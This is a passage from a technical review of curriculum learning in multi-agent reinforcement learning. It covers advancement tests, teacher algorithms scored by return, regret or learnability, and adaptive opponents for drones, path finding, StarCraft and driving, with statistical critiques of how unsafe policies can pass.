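The paper also credits the curriculum with about 14 percent fewer "convergence steps". The only matching figures in its results are average flight lengths, 302 steps with the curriculum and 350 without. That would mean the flights were more direct, not that learning was faster.

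### A margin for uneven results

A good average can hide occasional bad episodes. Phan, Romberg and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Based Curriculum Learning for Multi-Agent Path Finding*, designed an advancement test that takes the spread of results into account. Eight agents move on a grid with obstacles, and each has to reach its own goal. At first every goal lies within one cell of its agent's starting position. After each batch of 32 episodes, the test computes the average share of agents that reached their goals, μ, and the standard deviation of that share between episodes, σ. The permitted distance grows by one cell if

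μ − 2σ ≥ 0.75.

As the distance grows, the agents' areas begin to overlap and they have to get around each other.

Phan and colleagues describe the rule as giving about 97 percent confidence that the average is above 75 percent, but it is stricter than that. The uncertainty in an average of 32 episodes is σ/√32, less than a fifth of the standard deviation σ, and the rule subtracts two full standard deviations. If the results follow a normal curve, this means nearly every individual episode should reach 75 percent.

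Two teams can both average 87.5 percent and get different results. In the first team, seven of the eight agents arrive in every episode, so σ is zero and the team advances. In the second, all eight arrive in 28 episodes, but in the other four they block each other and none arrives. Here σ is about 0.34 and μ − 2σ is about 0.20, so the team stays at its current stage. Favoring the first team is sensible in shared airspace, since an occasional total jam is worse than one late drone. But the first team advances even though its eight agents have never all arrived in the same episode. If an episode scored 1 only when the whole team arrived, and 0 otherwise, a team would fail the test with a single failure in 32 episodes.

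The rule also does not measure collisions, because the simulator replaces any move that would cause one with a wait. A bad policy therefore causes congestion in the simulator, but with real drones it would cause crashes.

Phan and colleagues trained each method ten times. Direct training never produced a useful policy, but the curriculum did when combined with QMIX or QPLEX, two algorithms that divide the team's return among its members. The curriculum combined with MAPPO, which does not divide the return, did worse than PRIMAL, an earlier path-finding method trained without a curriculum. Policies trained with eight agents and QMIX still brought more than 70 percent of agents to their goals when 64 agents shared a map with few obstacles. No method got more than 25 percent of agents to their goals on mazes and maps divided into rooms, which were not part of training.

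Phan and colleagues compared different versions of the test for moving on, which few studies do. A threshold of 75 percent worked better than 25 or 50 percent. With the threshold at 25 percent, subtracting a margin of two standard deviations from the average worked better than subtracting one or three. They warn that too strict a test slows the curriculum and can leave agents overfitted to easy tasks. They did not test the average without a margin, so their experiments do not show whether the margin helps.

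*Confidence-Based Curricula for Multi-Agent Path Finding via Reinforcement Learning* (Phan, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach with a theoretical analysis of its strengths and limits and a second method, C3LARA. *Spatially Grouped Curriculum Learning for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Phan and Koenig, 2026) continues the approach by giving each agent a region that grows as the policies improve. Agents whose regions overlap train together, until all agents form one group.

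### A limit on collisions as well

Su and Aouf (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a safety condition to the advancement test. They train two drones to fly through a series of simulated mazes, using multi-agent soft actor-critic, a centralised-critic algorithm that rewards varied actions as well as high return. The curriculum works as follows:

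1. Every 100 training episodes, test the policies on the current maze.
2. Pass them if both drones arrive in a large enough share of episodes and the share of episodes with any collision is no higher than a ceiling. Each maze has its own two limits.
3. After a pass, retest every maze passed earlier, and put any that now fails back into training.
4. Record 15 new episodes in each passed maze and add them to the stored experience that the algorithm learns from.
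5. Move to the next maze, but keep drawing 40 percent of training episodes from earlier ones.

The last three steps are meant to prevent forgetting, which a later section covers. The collision ceiling stops a policy from advancing if it reaches the goal by rushing and hitting things. The success condition is also needed, because a policy can have few collisions and still rarely reach the goal. In a maze kept out of training, a version of the system with a simpler network collided in 5 percent of episodes, but both drones arrived in only 25 percent. The full system collided in 10 percent and succeeded in 75 percent.

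In the final evaluation, with 20 episodes per maze, the policies succeeded in 80 to 100 percent of episodes in the six mazes without moving obstacles. In five of these mazes, they collided in 0 to 15 percent of episodes. In the other, the fourth maze, they succeeded in 80 percent of episodes and collided in 40 percent. Su and Aouf count this as a pass because they required at least 75 percent success in that maze and allowed collisions in up to 40 percent of episodes.

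Those two rates add up to more than 100 percent because an episode can be a success and still include a collision. Success only requires both drones to arrive in time, even if they hit a wall or each other on the way. Of the 20 episodes, 16 were successes and 8 included a collision, so at least 4 were both, and between 8 and 12 were successes without a collision. If the test had counted only collision-free arrivals, the success rate would have been at most 60 percent, below the required 75.

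The two-part test is a clear improvement on a success threshold in principle, but the study does not measure its effect. In the fifth maze, the full system succeeded in 80 percent of episodes and collided in 5 percent, while the plain algorithm succeeded in 50 percent and collided in 40 percent. Su and Aouf cite this as support for the test. But the plain algorithm also lacks the full system's stored demonstrations, its specialised network and a rule that takes over steering when a drone gets stuck. The ablations all start from the same random initialisation and remove each of these three parts in turn, but never the curriculum. The steering rule made a large difference, as success in the fifth maze ended at about 40 percent without it.

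### How a bad policy can pass

None of the four studies trains the same system under two different kinds of rule, so there is no direct evidence about which kind leads to the safest policy. We can still calculate how often a bad policy would pass a given test.

Su and Aouf do not state how many episodes each advancement test contains. Suppose it is 20, the number in their final evaluation, and the collision ceiling is 40 percent. A policy that truly collides in half of its episodes meets the collision condition if it happens to collide in eight or fewer of the 20. The probability is

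P(X ≤ 8) = [C(20,0) + C(20,1) + … + C(20,8)] / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.252,

where C(20,i) is the number of ways to choose i episodes out of 20.

A policy that fails is tested again 100 training episodes later. If it does not improve and the tests are independent, the probability of meeting the collision condition at least once in five tries is 1 − (1 − 0.252)⁵, or about 77 percent. Over 1,500 episodes, the run length Su and Aouf use in their comparisons, there are 15 tests, and the probability rises to about 99 percent. The policy must also meet the success condition in the same test, so its chance of advancing is lower. But the collision ceiling alone does little to stop a policy whose true collision rate stays 10 points above it.

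The table compares this test with stricter ones. The last column is for a policy that should pass because its true collision rate is 30 percent of episodes.

| Test, with a 40% ceiling | Collisions allowed | True rate 50%: passes one test | True rate 50%: passes at least once in five | True rate 30%: passes one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 episodes | 8 | 25% | 77% | 89% |
| 100 episodes | 40 | 2.8% | 13% | 99% |
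| 20 episodes, 95% upper bound | 3 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 11% |
| 100 episodes, 95% upper bound | 31 | 0.01% | Under 0.1% | 63% |
| 20 episodes, then 100 new ones | 8, then 40 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 88% |

Running more episodes makes the bad policy pass less often and the good one more often, but it helps much less when a policy's collision rate is just above the ceiling. A policy with a true collision rate of 45 percent still passes a 100-episode test about 18 percent of the time, and passes at least one of five such tests about 64 percent of the time.

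A confidence bound makes the test stricter. The plain test requires an observed collision rate of no more than 40 percent. A 95 percent upper bound requires a result that a policy with a true rate of 40 percent would match or beat no more than 5 percent of the time, which allows only three collisions in 20 episodes. The drawback is that a policy safely below the ceiling passes only 11 percent of the time with 20 episodes (last column), compared with 63 percent with 100. Adopting a bound without adding episodes will therefore mostly slow the curriculum.

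Repeated testing also weakens the bound. A policy whose true collision rate is exactly 40 percent passes a single 100-episode test about 4 percent of the time, but it passes at least one of five such tests about 18 percent of the time. A designer who expects to run five tests and wants to keep the overall chance of a false pass near 5 percent needs a 99 percent bound on each test, which allows 28 collisions instead of 31.

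The confirmation test in the last row is often the best choice for the number of episodes it uses. When a policy passes the short test, the trainer freezes it and runs 100 new episodes with learning switched off. The episodes have to be new because, if the policy passed by luck, reusing the old ones would count the same luck again. The long test runs only after a pass, so an attempt by the bad policy takes 45 episodes on average, less than half as many as running 100 every time. The bad policy also advances less often than under the plain 100-episode test.

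The rule of Li and colleagues has a similar weakness, although it uses 100 episodes. It checks the last 100 after every new episode, so a policy has many chances to pass by luck. Suppose a policy stops improving at a true success rate of 85 percent. It has about a 10 percent chance of reaching 90 successes in any block of 100 episodes. The chance that at least one of ten separate blocks passes is about 65 percent over 1,000 episodes, and the overlapping windows can only increase it. The policy also keeps changing during these training episodes, so the average describes a mixture of recent policies instead of the one that advances. A confirmation test on the frozen policy would address both problems.

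A good policy can also fail a retest by chance and be sent back. Suppose a policy's true collision rate is 30 percent in each of five earlier mazes, and each retest runs 20 episodes and allows collisions in at most 40 percent of them. The policy will fail at least one of the five retests about 45 percent of the time, even though its performance has not declined. Under Su and Aouf's scheme, the only consequence is some extra training in a maze the policy can already handle.

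A policy that wrongly passes a test in the middle of a curriculum can also often recover, because it keeps learning and may keep practising the earlier scenarios. After the last stage, no further training can correct the mistake, and a failure-rate ceiling anywhere near 40 percent would be useless for deciding whether real drones should fly. The finished policy needs a separate test with far tighter bounds on its failure rate, which a later section works out.

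## Letting an algorithm choose the next scenario

An advancement test decides when training moves on, but a person has usually decided beforehand what comes next. A teacher algorithm makes both decisions from the learner's results. For the drone crossing, the designer would supply only a range of settings, such as two to eight drones and various starting gaps, and the teacher would pick the settings for each batch of episodes. Most teachers repeat four steps:

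1. Choose or generate a batch of scenarios.
2. Run the current policy in them, usually training on the results.
3. Score each scenario from what happened.
4. Make high-scoring scenarios more likely in the next batch.

The curriculum depends mostly on how the teacher scores scenarios. If every scenario gets the same score, the result is domain randomisation. The common scores are return, learning progress, regret and learnability. Researchers designed these to speed up learning, and none reflects unsafe events unless the designer includes those events in the reward or the definition of success.

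### Self-paced learning

Zhao, Li and Pajarinen (2025), in *Learning Progress Driven Multi-Agent Curriculum*, use a teacher to choose the number of agents. They start from self-paced reinforcement learning, a method for single learners that scores scenarios by return. The teacher keeps a probability distribution pₖ over the number of agents c. At each update it looks for a new distribution pₖ₊₁ that solves

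minimise D(pₖ₊₁ ‖ μ), subject to E[J(π, c)] ≥ L and D(pₖ ‖ pₖ₊₁) ≤ ε.

Here μ is the target distribution, in this case a single team size, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The first condition keeps the expected return above a threshold L, and the second limits how far the distribution can move in one update.

The algorithm solves this in two phases. While the average return is below L, the teacher shifts towards team sizes with higher returns, regardless of the target. Once the average reaches L, the teacher shifts towards the target size, and stops whenever the return falls below L again. Zhao and colleagues usually set L to about 80 percent of the performance they expect on the final task, and ε to 0.05. They draw each team size from a bell curve and round it to a whole number of agents. In one task the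 curve starts with a mean of 10 agents and a standard deviation of 5. If the spread stayed the same, one update could move the mean by at most √(2 × 0.05 × 5²), or about 1.6 agents.

Return is a noisy score for a scenario because each episode yields only one value, and the noise is worse when rewards are rare. Scoring by return can also favour scenarios where the policy has little left to learn, such as those with a team so large that random movement completes the task and earns a high return. When a large team shares a reward, it is harder to tell which agent earned it.

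Zhao and colleagues' own method, SPMARL, keeps the second phase but changes the score in the first phase to learning progress:

LP(c) = ½ E[(R − V(s))²],

where R is the return from state s onwards and V(s) is the critic's prediction of it. They reason that the critic's predictions settle down when the policy stops changing, so a large error points to team sizes where the policy is still learning. The error is also available at every step of an episode, which makes it less noisy than the return. An earlier draft of the paper calls this score the critic loss, while the published version calls it a temporal-difference error. The formula is the same in both, but the published version adds that R is usually itself an estimate, made from the next reward and the critic's next prediction.

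The critic's error can stay high after learning has stopped. Take a scenario that pays 1 for success and 0 for failure, where the policy succeeds with probability p and the critic correctly predicts p at the start. The expected squared error of that prediction against the actual outcome is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p),

which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 even if the policy never improves again. To some extent, then, the score measures how unpredictable the outcome is rather than how much the policy is learning.

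### Why the right order depends on the task

Zhao and colleagues tested SPMARL on three benchmarks with rare rewards:

- In the landmark task, eight agents try to cover eight landmarks. The team earns nothing at a given step unless it covers at least four, and then it earns one point for each.
- In the XOR game, each of N players picks one of N actions, and the team earns a reward only if they all pick different ones. The final task has 20 players.
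- In StarCraft II, teams of five to eight units fight an equally large team run by the game's built-in AI. The only reward comes at the end, for winning or losing.

The table shows performance on the final task, averaged over all of training, so a method that learns early scores higher than one that reaches the same level late. The fixed schedule adds agents in the first two benchmarks, but in StarCraft it starts with 15 and reduces the number. VACL, an automatic method, favours scenarios with higher returns, while ALP-GMM favours those where the return has recently changed most.

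| Method | Landmarks (return) | XOR (return) | StarCraft 5 v 5 (wins) | 6 v 6 | 7 v 7 | 8 v 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed schedule | 0 | 26.8 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| VACL | 24.4 | 0 | 47% | 37% | 28% | 22% |
| ALP-GMM | 24.7 | 104.8 | 55% | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| Self-paced, scored by return | 27.5 | 141.5 | 54% | 13% | 8% | 11% |
| SPMARL | 33.4 | 143.1 | 55% | 45% | 38% | 31% |

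SPMARL is the only method that does well everywhere, but its lead is often small. It did not significantly outperform ALP-GMM in the two smaller StarCraft battles, or the return-based version in the XOR game and the smallest battle. On two further tasks with frequent rewards, it did about as well as the other methods, which suggests that these teachers help mainly when an untrained team rarely earns a reward.

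The earlier draft also tested a random curriculum, which drew team sizes from the same bell curve throughout training. It did surprisingly well in the eight-agent landmark task, where direct training and a few-to-more schedule failed. In a ten-player version of the XOR game, the random curriculum failed and the few-to-more schedule eventually found the best policy, although more slowly than the self-paced methods.

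The difference comes from how often an untrained team succeeds by luck. In the landmark task, a team of three can never earn a reward because it cannot cover four landmarks, but a team of 20 can cover them just by moving around. The random curriculum happened to supply larger teams because it drew between six and 20 agents, with an average of about 11. In the XOR game, a team of two will find the reward almost at once, but a team of 20 may never find it. Random choices succeed there with probability N!/Nᴺ, which is one in two for two players, about one in 2,800 for ten, and about one in 43 million for 20.

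A drone crossing is more like the XOR game, because each extra drone is another one to avoid. Searching an area with several drones is more like the landmark task, but only if coverage is the only goal. Twenty drones cover an area more easily than eight, but they form 190 pairs that could collide instead of 28. A teacher that scores only coverage could start training in the most crowded airspace because coverage is easiest there.

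### Choosing scenarios relevant to the final task

SPMARL changes one number, so it is obvious which scenarios are close to the final task. When scenarios differ in several ways, a teacher needs some other measure of relevance. Wu, Hao and colleagues, in *PORTAL* (2024), combine relevance with difficulty. Their teacher works from a fixed list of candidate scenarios:

1. Train on the current scenario until the policy stops improving.
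2. Run the policy briefly in every remaining candidate, and use its average return there as a measure of difficulty.
3. Keep the candidates whose average return lies between a lower and an upper limit.
4. From these, train next on the one most similar to the final task, and drop any easier candidates from the list.

To measure similarity, PORTAL describes the observations that the policy collects in each scenario as a mixture of K bell curves. The distance between scenarios i and j is

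d(i, j) = ½ Σₖ wₖ (mᵢₖ − mⱼₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (mᵢₖ − mⱼₖ),

where mᵢₖ is the centre of curve k in scenario i, wₖ is the weight of that curve, and S describes the spread of the curves. Two scenarios are close if the same policy typically observes similar things in both.

One of the final tasks is a StarCraft battle of seven marines against nine. After the policy had learned to fight five against six, three candidates for the next task were of medium difficulty: eight against ten, 20 against 20 and 25 against 25. PORTAL picked eight against ten, where the team is two units short, as in the final battle. Wu and colleagues also tried the other candidates instead, and PORTAL's choice led to the best results in the final battle.

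However, the curriculum's benefit depended on the network. With PORTAL's network, which weights each nearby unit by its relevance, the curriculum raised the final win rate from 22 percent under direct training to 56 percent. With a network that just adds up information about the other units, the same curriculum left the win rate at 22 percent. In the other two series of battles, PORTAL chose the same sequence as Wang and colleagues' few-to-more method, so its advantage over that method there must come from the network or the learning algorithm. All of these results use three seeds.

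A teacher can also create new scenarios instead of choosing from a list. *CCL* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) combines and mutates earlier scenarios, changing each agent's part separately. Its policies succeeded in 95 to 99 percent of episodes on five cooperative tasks with rare rewards, compared with 90 to 95 percent for VACL and about 2 percent or less for direct training. The paper describes its score as favouring scenarios with middling success rates, but the printed formula scores those scenarios lowest, so it is unclear which rule produced the results.

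### Regret

A low return can mean that a scenario is hard, or that it is impossible. If a teacher simply looks for scenarios where the policy does badly, it may end up blocking the airspace with a wall that no drone could pass. Regret avoids this by comparing the policy with the best one possible. For a scenario θ it is

Regret(π, θ) = J(π*, θ) − J(π, θ),

where π* is the best policy for that scenario. An impossible scenario has no regret, because the best policy fails there too.

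Regret is the usual score in unsupervised environment design, a line of research on automatic curricula that mostly trains single agents. It treats training as a game in which the teacher looks for the scenario with the highest regret and the learner tries to reduce it. If neither side can improve any further, the policy solves

min over π of max over θ of Regret(π, θ),

so no other policy has a lower worst-case regret. If some policy can solve every solvable scenario, then under certain conditions on the reward the learner's policy must do so too.

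The best possible return is rarely known, so each method has to estimate regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) describes how PAIRED trains a second policy alongside the learner. A third network generates the scenarios and receives a reward equal to the second policy's return minus the learner's. Prioritized Level Replay generates scenarios at random, stores those with the highest estimated regret and trains the learner on them again. It also favours stored scenarios that it has not used recently. ACCEL makes small random changes to scenarios with high estimated regret, so difficult features can build up over time.

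The last two methods usually estimate regret with one of two formulas. Positive value loss is

PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(0, Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ), with δₖ = rₖ + γV(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ),

where T is the episode length, δₖ is how much better step k turned out than the critic predicted, and λ sets how much later steps count. Maximum Monte Carlo is

MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (Rₘₐₓ − V(sₜ)),

where Rₘₐₓ is the highest return the policy has ever achieved in that scenario.

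Both formulas can miss the hardest scenarios. Mead and colleagues point out that PVL is high when an episode goes better than expected, whereas a hard scenario usually goes worse. MaxMC needs at least one good episode to recognize a hard scenario. If a drone has crashed every time at a difficult but passable gap, Rₘₐₓ and the regret estimate are both low, even though the true regret is close to its maximum.

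Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested what these estimates measure. They collected 2,500 scenarios for a single simulated robot, spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 100 percent, and compared the scores with the robot's success rates. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate, whereas a regret estimate should fall. PVL was so noisy that it often gave high scores to scenarios the robot had already solved. The stored scenarios were also often ones the policy could already solve. On average over training, it succeeded in 84 to 85 percent of attempts at those chosen by Prioritized Level Replay, and in 94 to 97 percent at those chosen by ACCEL.

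A closer approximation of true regret worked much better. In the single-robot task, Rutherford and colleagues obtained one by choosing only from solvable scenarios and scoring each by its failure rate. This approach did about as well as their own method, which suggests that the problem lies in the estimates rather than in regret itself. But it requires knowing which scenarios are solvable. Without that information, the same score favoured impossible scenarios and worked poorly.

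### When regret cannot fall any further

Choosing scenarios by regret can hold up learning even when regret is measured perfectly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for a correct turn and −1 for a wrong one. An agent that knew which maze it was in would always get 1. Since it can't know, it averages 0 at best across the two mazes, and guessing at random leaves a regret of 1 in each. The other scenarios are ordinary mazes with a maximum reward of 0.9, and their regret never exceeds 0.9. The teacher therefore keeps choosing the T-mazes, where the agent has nothing more to learn, over ordinary mazes where it could still improve.

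The same could happen in shared airspace. If an approaching aircraft may turn either way without warning, no policy can always choose the right response, so that encounter will always have some regret. A teacher that selects scenarios only by highest regret could keep choosing it while the policy never learns to handle easier crossings.

Beukman and colleagues' solution, ReMiDi, trains in rounds, starting with an ordinary regret-based teacher. The next round excludes scenarios that are indistinguishable to the policy from those it has already trained on, and changes the policy only in situations that don't arise in those earlier scenarios. This preserves the worst-case guarantee from the first round while improving the policy elsewhere.

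In one test, an agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers, and the teacher could show or hide the answer. A wrong pull was penalized more when the answer was hidden, so Prioritized Level Replay trained almost entirely on hidden answers. Its agent then did poorly even when the answer was visible. ReMiDi's agent was always right when it could see the answer, and did no worse than Prioritized Level Replay's when it could not. In walking tasks, ReMiDi also had a higher return with all four simulated robots.

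Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to produce the problem, and they acknowledge that it has caused little trouble in earlier benchmarks. One reason may be that current estimates of regret are too inaccurate to keep a teacher choosing the same scenarios. ReMiDi also requires knowing which situations each scenario can produce. That is easy in a small maze but could be difficult with several drones that are all still learning.

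A further objection is that the learner and teacher may never reach the point where the guarantee applies. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, argue that PAIRED is unlikely to reach it, because both sides are neural networks that keep changing in response to each other. Their teacher instead assigns a probability yᵢ to each scenario in a fixed set and maximises

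Σᵢ yᵢsᵢ − α Σᵢ yᵢ log yᵢ,

where sᵢ is the score of scenario i. The second term rewards spreading the probability over many scenarios. With regret as the score, and under their stated assumptions, training provably approaches a point where small changes to the policy or the probabilities bring almost no further gain. This is a weaker result than finding the best policy overall. The version they used in practice dropped some of the assumptions because it performed better that way, and it beat earlier methods in two of three environments.

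### Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues avoid estimating the best possible return. They score a scenario by its learnability,

p(1 − p),

where p is the policy's success probability there. They interpret p as the chance of a success to learn from and 1 − p as the room for improvement. The score is highest at 50 percent success and zero for scenarios that the policy always or never solves. Their method, Sampling for Learnability, works as follows:

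1. Generate several thousand random scenarios, for example 5,000.
2. Run the current policy in all of them without training, and estimate p for each.
3. Keep the scenarios with the highest learnability, for example the top 100.
4. Train on these, with or without some random scenarios mixed in, then return to step 1 after a set number of updates.

Unlike most work in this area, the study includes a test with several learners. Four robots had to reach their goals on a cluttered map while avoiding obstacles and each other. The method scored each scenario by summing p(1 − p) over the four robots. With five seeds, it outperformed Prioritized Level Replay, ACCEL and domain randomisation on random maps with four robots and on hand-made maps with one to ten. The regret-based methods did no better than domain randomisation. All methods had the same number of policy updates, but this method's extra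 trial runs took time, and a full run lasted about 25 hours, compared with about 18 for ACCEL.

In the single-robot version, all methods had similar average success rates. But when each policy was tested on its own worst scenarios, those trained with learnability succeeded more often. That is encouraging for safety, although the test counted successes and did not report collisions separately.

Later work has not settled which score is better. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts p(1 − p) because of Rutherford and colleagues' results. Mead and colleagues found that this score did poorly in mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can walk around the door, and only a few require it to fetch the key first. Learnability depends only on whether the agent succeeded, which may be too little information to identify these few mazes.

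Mead and colleagues propose another regret estimate, maximised negative advantage. When the critic predicts a high return at some point in an episode and the agent then fails to achieve it, the estimate counts the shortfall as regret. A scenario the policy has never solved scores zero, since it may be impossible. Using this estimate in place of PVL or MaxMC turned Prioritized Level Replay from one of the weakest methods in the key mazes into one of the strongest. Their full method, which builds each maze while the agent explores it, did better still but took about four times as long to train. All the experiments used a single agent in a grid world, with eight runs per method.

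*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) keeps PVL but adds the error of a second network that predicts what the agent will observe next. It also raises a scenario's priority if estimated regret on other scenarios fell after the policy trained on it. The method solved 22 percent more single-agent test mazes than ACCEL after the same number of updates, and took 6 percent longer. The priority bonus is a rough measure of how much a scenario helps with others, because each batch contains many scenarios and the method can't isolate which of them caused the improvement.

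Most of these methods also depend on random generation to produce the important scenarios, because the teacher can select only scenarios it has generated. If one random layout in 10,000 contains a particular dangerous conflict, a sample of 5,000 layouts has only a 39 percent chance of including it.

### A scenario that succeeds 99 times in 100

Two scenarios from the drone crossing show what these scores mean for safety. The policy succeeds in 50 percent of episodes in one and in 99 percent in the other. Their learnability is

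0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099,

so a teacher that samples in proportion to learnability trains on the second scenario about 25 times less often. If the remaining failures are collisions, a fleet that flies this crossing 1,000 times a day would have about ten collisions a day.

The other scores don't solve the problem. The table assumes that success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, and that the best policy always succeeds in a solvable scenario.

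| Success rate of the policy | Return | True regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1%, but solvable | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0%, impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With true regret, the scenario with a 99 percent success rate gets one-fiftieth the weight of the one with a 50 percent success rate. A self-paced teacher with a threshold of 80 percent would already be moving on from the 99 percent scenario. The critic's error in SPMARL can behave like learnability, as calculated above. A larger penalty for collisions would raise the regret but not learnability, which depends only on the success rate.

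The teacher may never choose scenarios in which the policy rarely fails. Sampling for Learnability keeps only the top-scoring scenarios, so it drops a scenario that scores 0.0099 if enough others score higher. The teacher also has to estimate p from a limited number of trials. A policy with a 99 percent success rate has about a 90 percent chance of showing no failures in ten trial episodes, which would make the scenario's estimated learnability zero.

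Learnability can continue to favour harder scenarios even after rare failures in common ones have become the main danger. Suppose the scenario with a 99 percent success rate makes up 98 percent of real flights, and the one with a 50 percent success rate makes up the other 2 percent. At first, each causes about half of all failures. If training raises success in the harder scenario to 90 percent, the overall failure rate falls from 1.98 to 1.18 percent, and the common scenario now causes 83 percent of the remaining failures. Learnability still favours the harder scenario by about nine to one because it does not account for how often each scenario occurs in the target distribution.

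Moving the peak of the score does not work either. Rutherford and colleagues tried peaks other than 50 percent success, and the single robot did best with the peak at 60 percent and poorly with it at 99 percent. A policy has very few failures to learn from in scenarios where it almost always succeeds, so concentrating on those scenarios wastes most of the training.

The designer can at least score the team's whole episode instead of each drone. If four drones each succeed 99 percent of the time and fail independently, all four succeed in about 96 percent of episodes. The learnability of the team's result is then about 15 percent of its maximum, compared with 4 percent when the teacher scores each drone separately. The designer can also reserve a fixed share of episodes for the target distribution. This keeps common scenarios in training, but a one-in-a-hundred collision will still appear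 in only about one of every hundred reserved episodes. Some teachers choose scenarios by cost as well as return, as the section on safety limits describes.

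## Making the other agents harder to deal with

A curriculum can raise the difficulty by changing how the other agents act, as well as by adding more of them. The intruders in Li and colleagues' air traffic study flew straight at constant speed, which makes them easy to predict. A drone that speeds up when it should give way is much harder to deal with, even in the same airspace. The other agents' behaviour can come from a script, a second learning algorithm, copies of the policy itself, or a search for encounters that the policy handles badly.

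### Scripts with adjustable difficulty

The built-in opponents in StarCraft II have ten strength levels, and researchers normally train against level 7 throughout. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage*, start at level 5 and let the level follow the team's results:

1. At each evaluation, play 32 battles at the current level and record the win rate and average return.
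2. Compute the average, spread and trend of the last 20 evaluations.
3. Go up one level if the win rate is high, the results are steady and the trend is upward.
4. Go down one level if the trend is downward and either the win rate is low or the return is falling faster and faster.

In a battle of eight units against nine, the method won about 40 percent of the time after 5 million steps, roughly 30 percentage points more than QMIX, the algorithm it builds on. But the method also includes a new way to credit each agent for its part in the result. Without this credit method, the final win rate in another battle fell from 80 to 68 percent, and in a third the policy began to get worse after about 600,000 steps. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the level changes, because each promotion temporarily lowers performance. No experiment keeps the new credit method while holding the opponents at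 level 7, so the curriculum's own contribution is unknown.

The printed settings also need checking before anyone copies them. Promotion requires a trend above 0.2, but even a team that switches from losing every battle to winning every battle halfway through the 20 evaluations has a slope of only about 0.075. The trend also includes a term for the return, but the rule requires steady results, which keep that term small. These settings would make promotion practically impossible, so the experiments probably used other values.

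Levels 8 to 10 are harder because the opponents cheat, for example by seeing the whole map. If traffic were made harder in this way, some cars would see around corners, and a policy might learn defences it never needs on a real road.

Scripted traffic can instead vary in driving style. *Bilevel Multi-Armed Bandit-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surrounds one learning car with aggressive, moderate and conservative drivers at an intersection without traffic lights. The teacher chooses the number of vehicles and whether the learning car turns or goes straight.

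In *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios* (Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues, 2025), the teacher also sets each vehicle's destination, desired speed and position in its lane. The teacher builds on ACCEL, one of the regret-based teachers described earlier. Only one car learns, using a camera, and it is tested at simulated intersections it has not seen before. Density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum allowed.

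| Traffic density | Success, domain randomisation | Success, curriculum | Collisions, domain randomisation | Collisions, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 80% | 29% | 20% |
| 75% | 55% | 68% | 45% | 32% |
| 100% | 35% | 56% | 65% | 44% |

The paper's summary reports gains of 9 percent in light traffic and 21 percent in heavy traffic. These are percentage-point gains over domain randomisation; the relative gains are 13 and 60 percent. A car trained on a fixed set of scenarios did much worse, succeeding 45 percent of the time in light traffic and 16 percent in heavy traffic. The curriculum-trained car also drove slightly faster than the one trained with domain randomisation, so it did not avoid collisions by driving more slowly.

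Part of the gain may be faster learning rather than a better final policy. At 75 percent density, the curriculum's lead in success rate shrank from 33 points after 1 million updates to 13 points after 2 million, and domain randomisation was still improving. By the end, the curriculum was also training the car in heavier traffic than domain randomisation was, so random scenarios with more vehicles might have done as well. The study reports no repeated training runs. If each figure comes from 100 test episodes, chance could explain the 9-point gain but probably not the 21-point one.

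### Traffic that learns to help or hinder

A script reacts the same way however good the policy becomes. Abouelazm, Ratz and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse and Adaptive Behavior Curriculum for Autonomous Driving*, replace it with a teacher that learns to drive the surrounding cars. Eight of these cars share an intersection with the student, a single car that learns from a camera and a laser scanner. A setting λ tells the teacher how difficult to be, from 1 (helpful) through 0 (selfish) to −1 (hostile). Apart from a special case near λ = 0, each surrounding car earns

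(1 − K) · max(0.1, 1 − |λ|) · R_own + K · λ · R_student, with K = exp(−d²/2σ²),

where R_own is its reward for driving well, R_student is the student's reward, d is the distance between them, and σ is 5. At λ = −1, a nearby car gains when the student does badly. At 15 metres K is only 0.01, so distant cars mostly just drive.

The teacher and student take turns training for ten rounds each. The teacher trains at random settings, and its policy stays fixed while the student trains. The traffic becomes harder when the student succeeds in more than 75 percent of episodes and easier when it succeeds in fewer than 25 percent. The student also returns to easier levels 30 percent of the time, to limit forgetting.

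The test used three intersections kept out of training. It compared the student with a car trained only in the simulator's rule-based traffic.

| Test traffic | Trained with | Success | Collision | Left the road | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Curriculum | 72% | 21% | 7% | 0% |
| Rule-based | Rules | 76% | 3% | 3% | 18% |
| Helpful (λ = 1) | Curriculum | 65% | 31% | 0% | 4% |
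| Helpful (λ = 1) | Rules | 43% | 38% | 1% | 18% |
| Selfish (λ = 0) | Curriculum | 45% | 53% | 2% | 0% |
| Selfish (λ = 0) | Rules | 47% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Hostile (λ = −1) | Curriculum | 40% | 58% | 2% | 0% |
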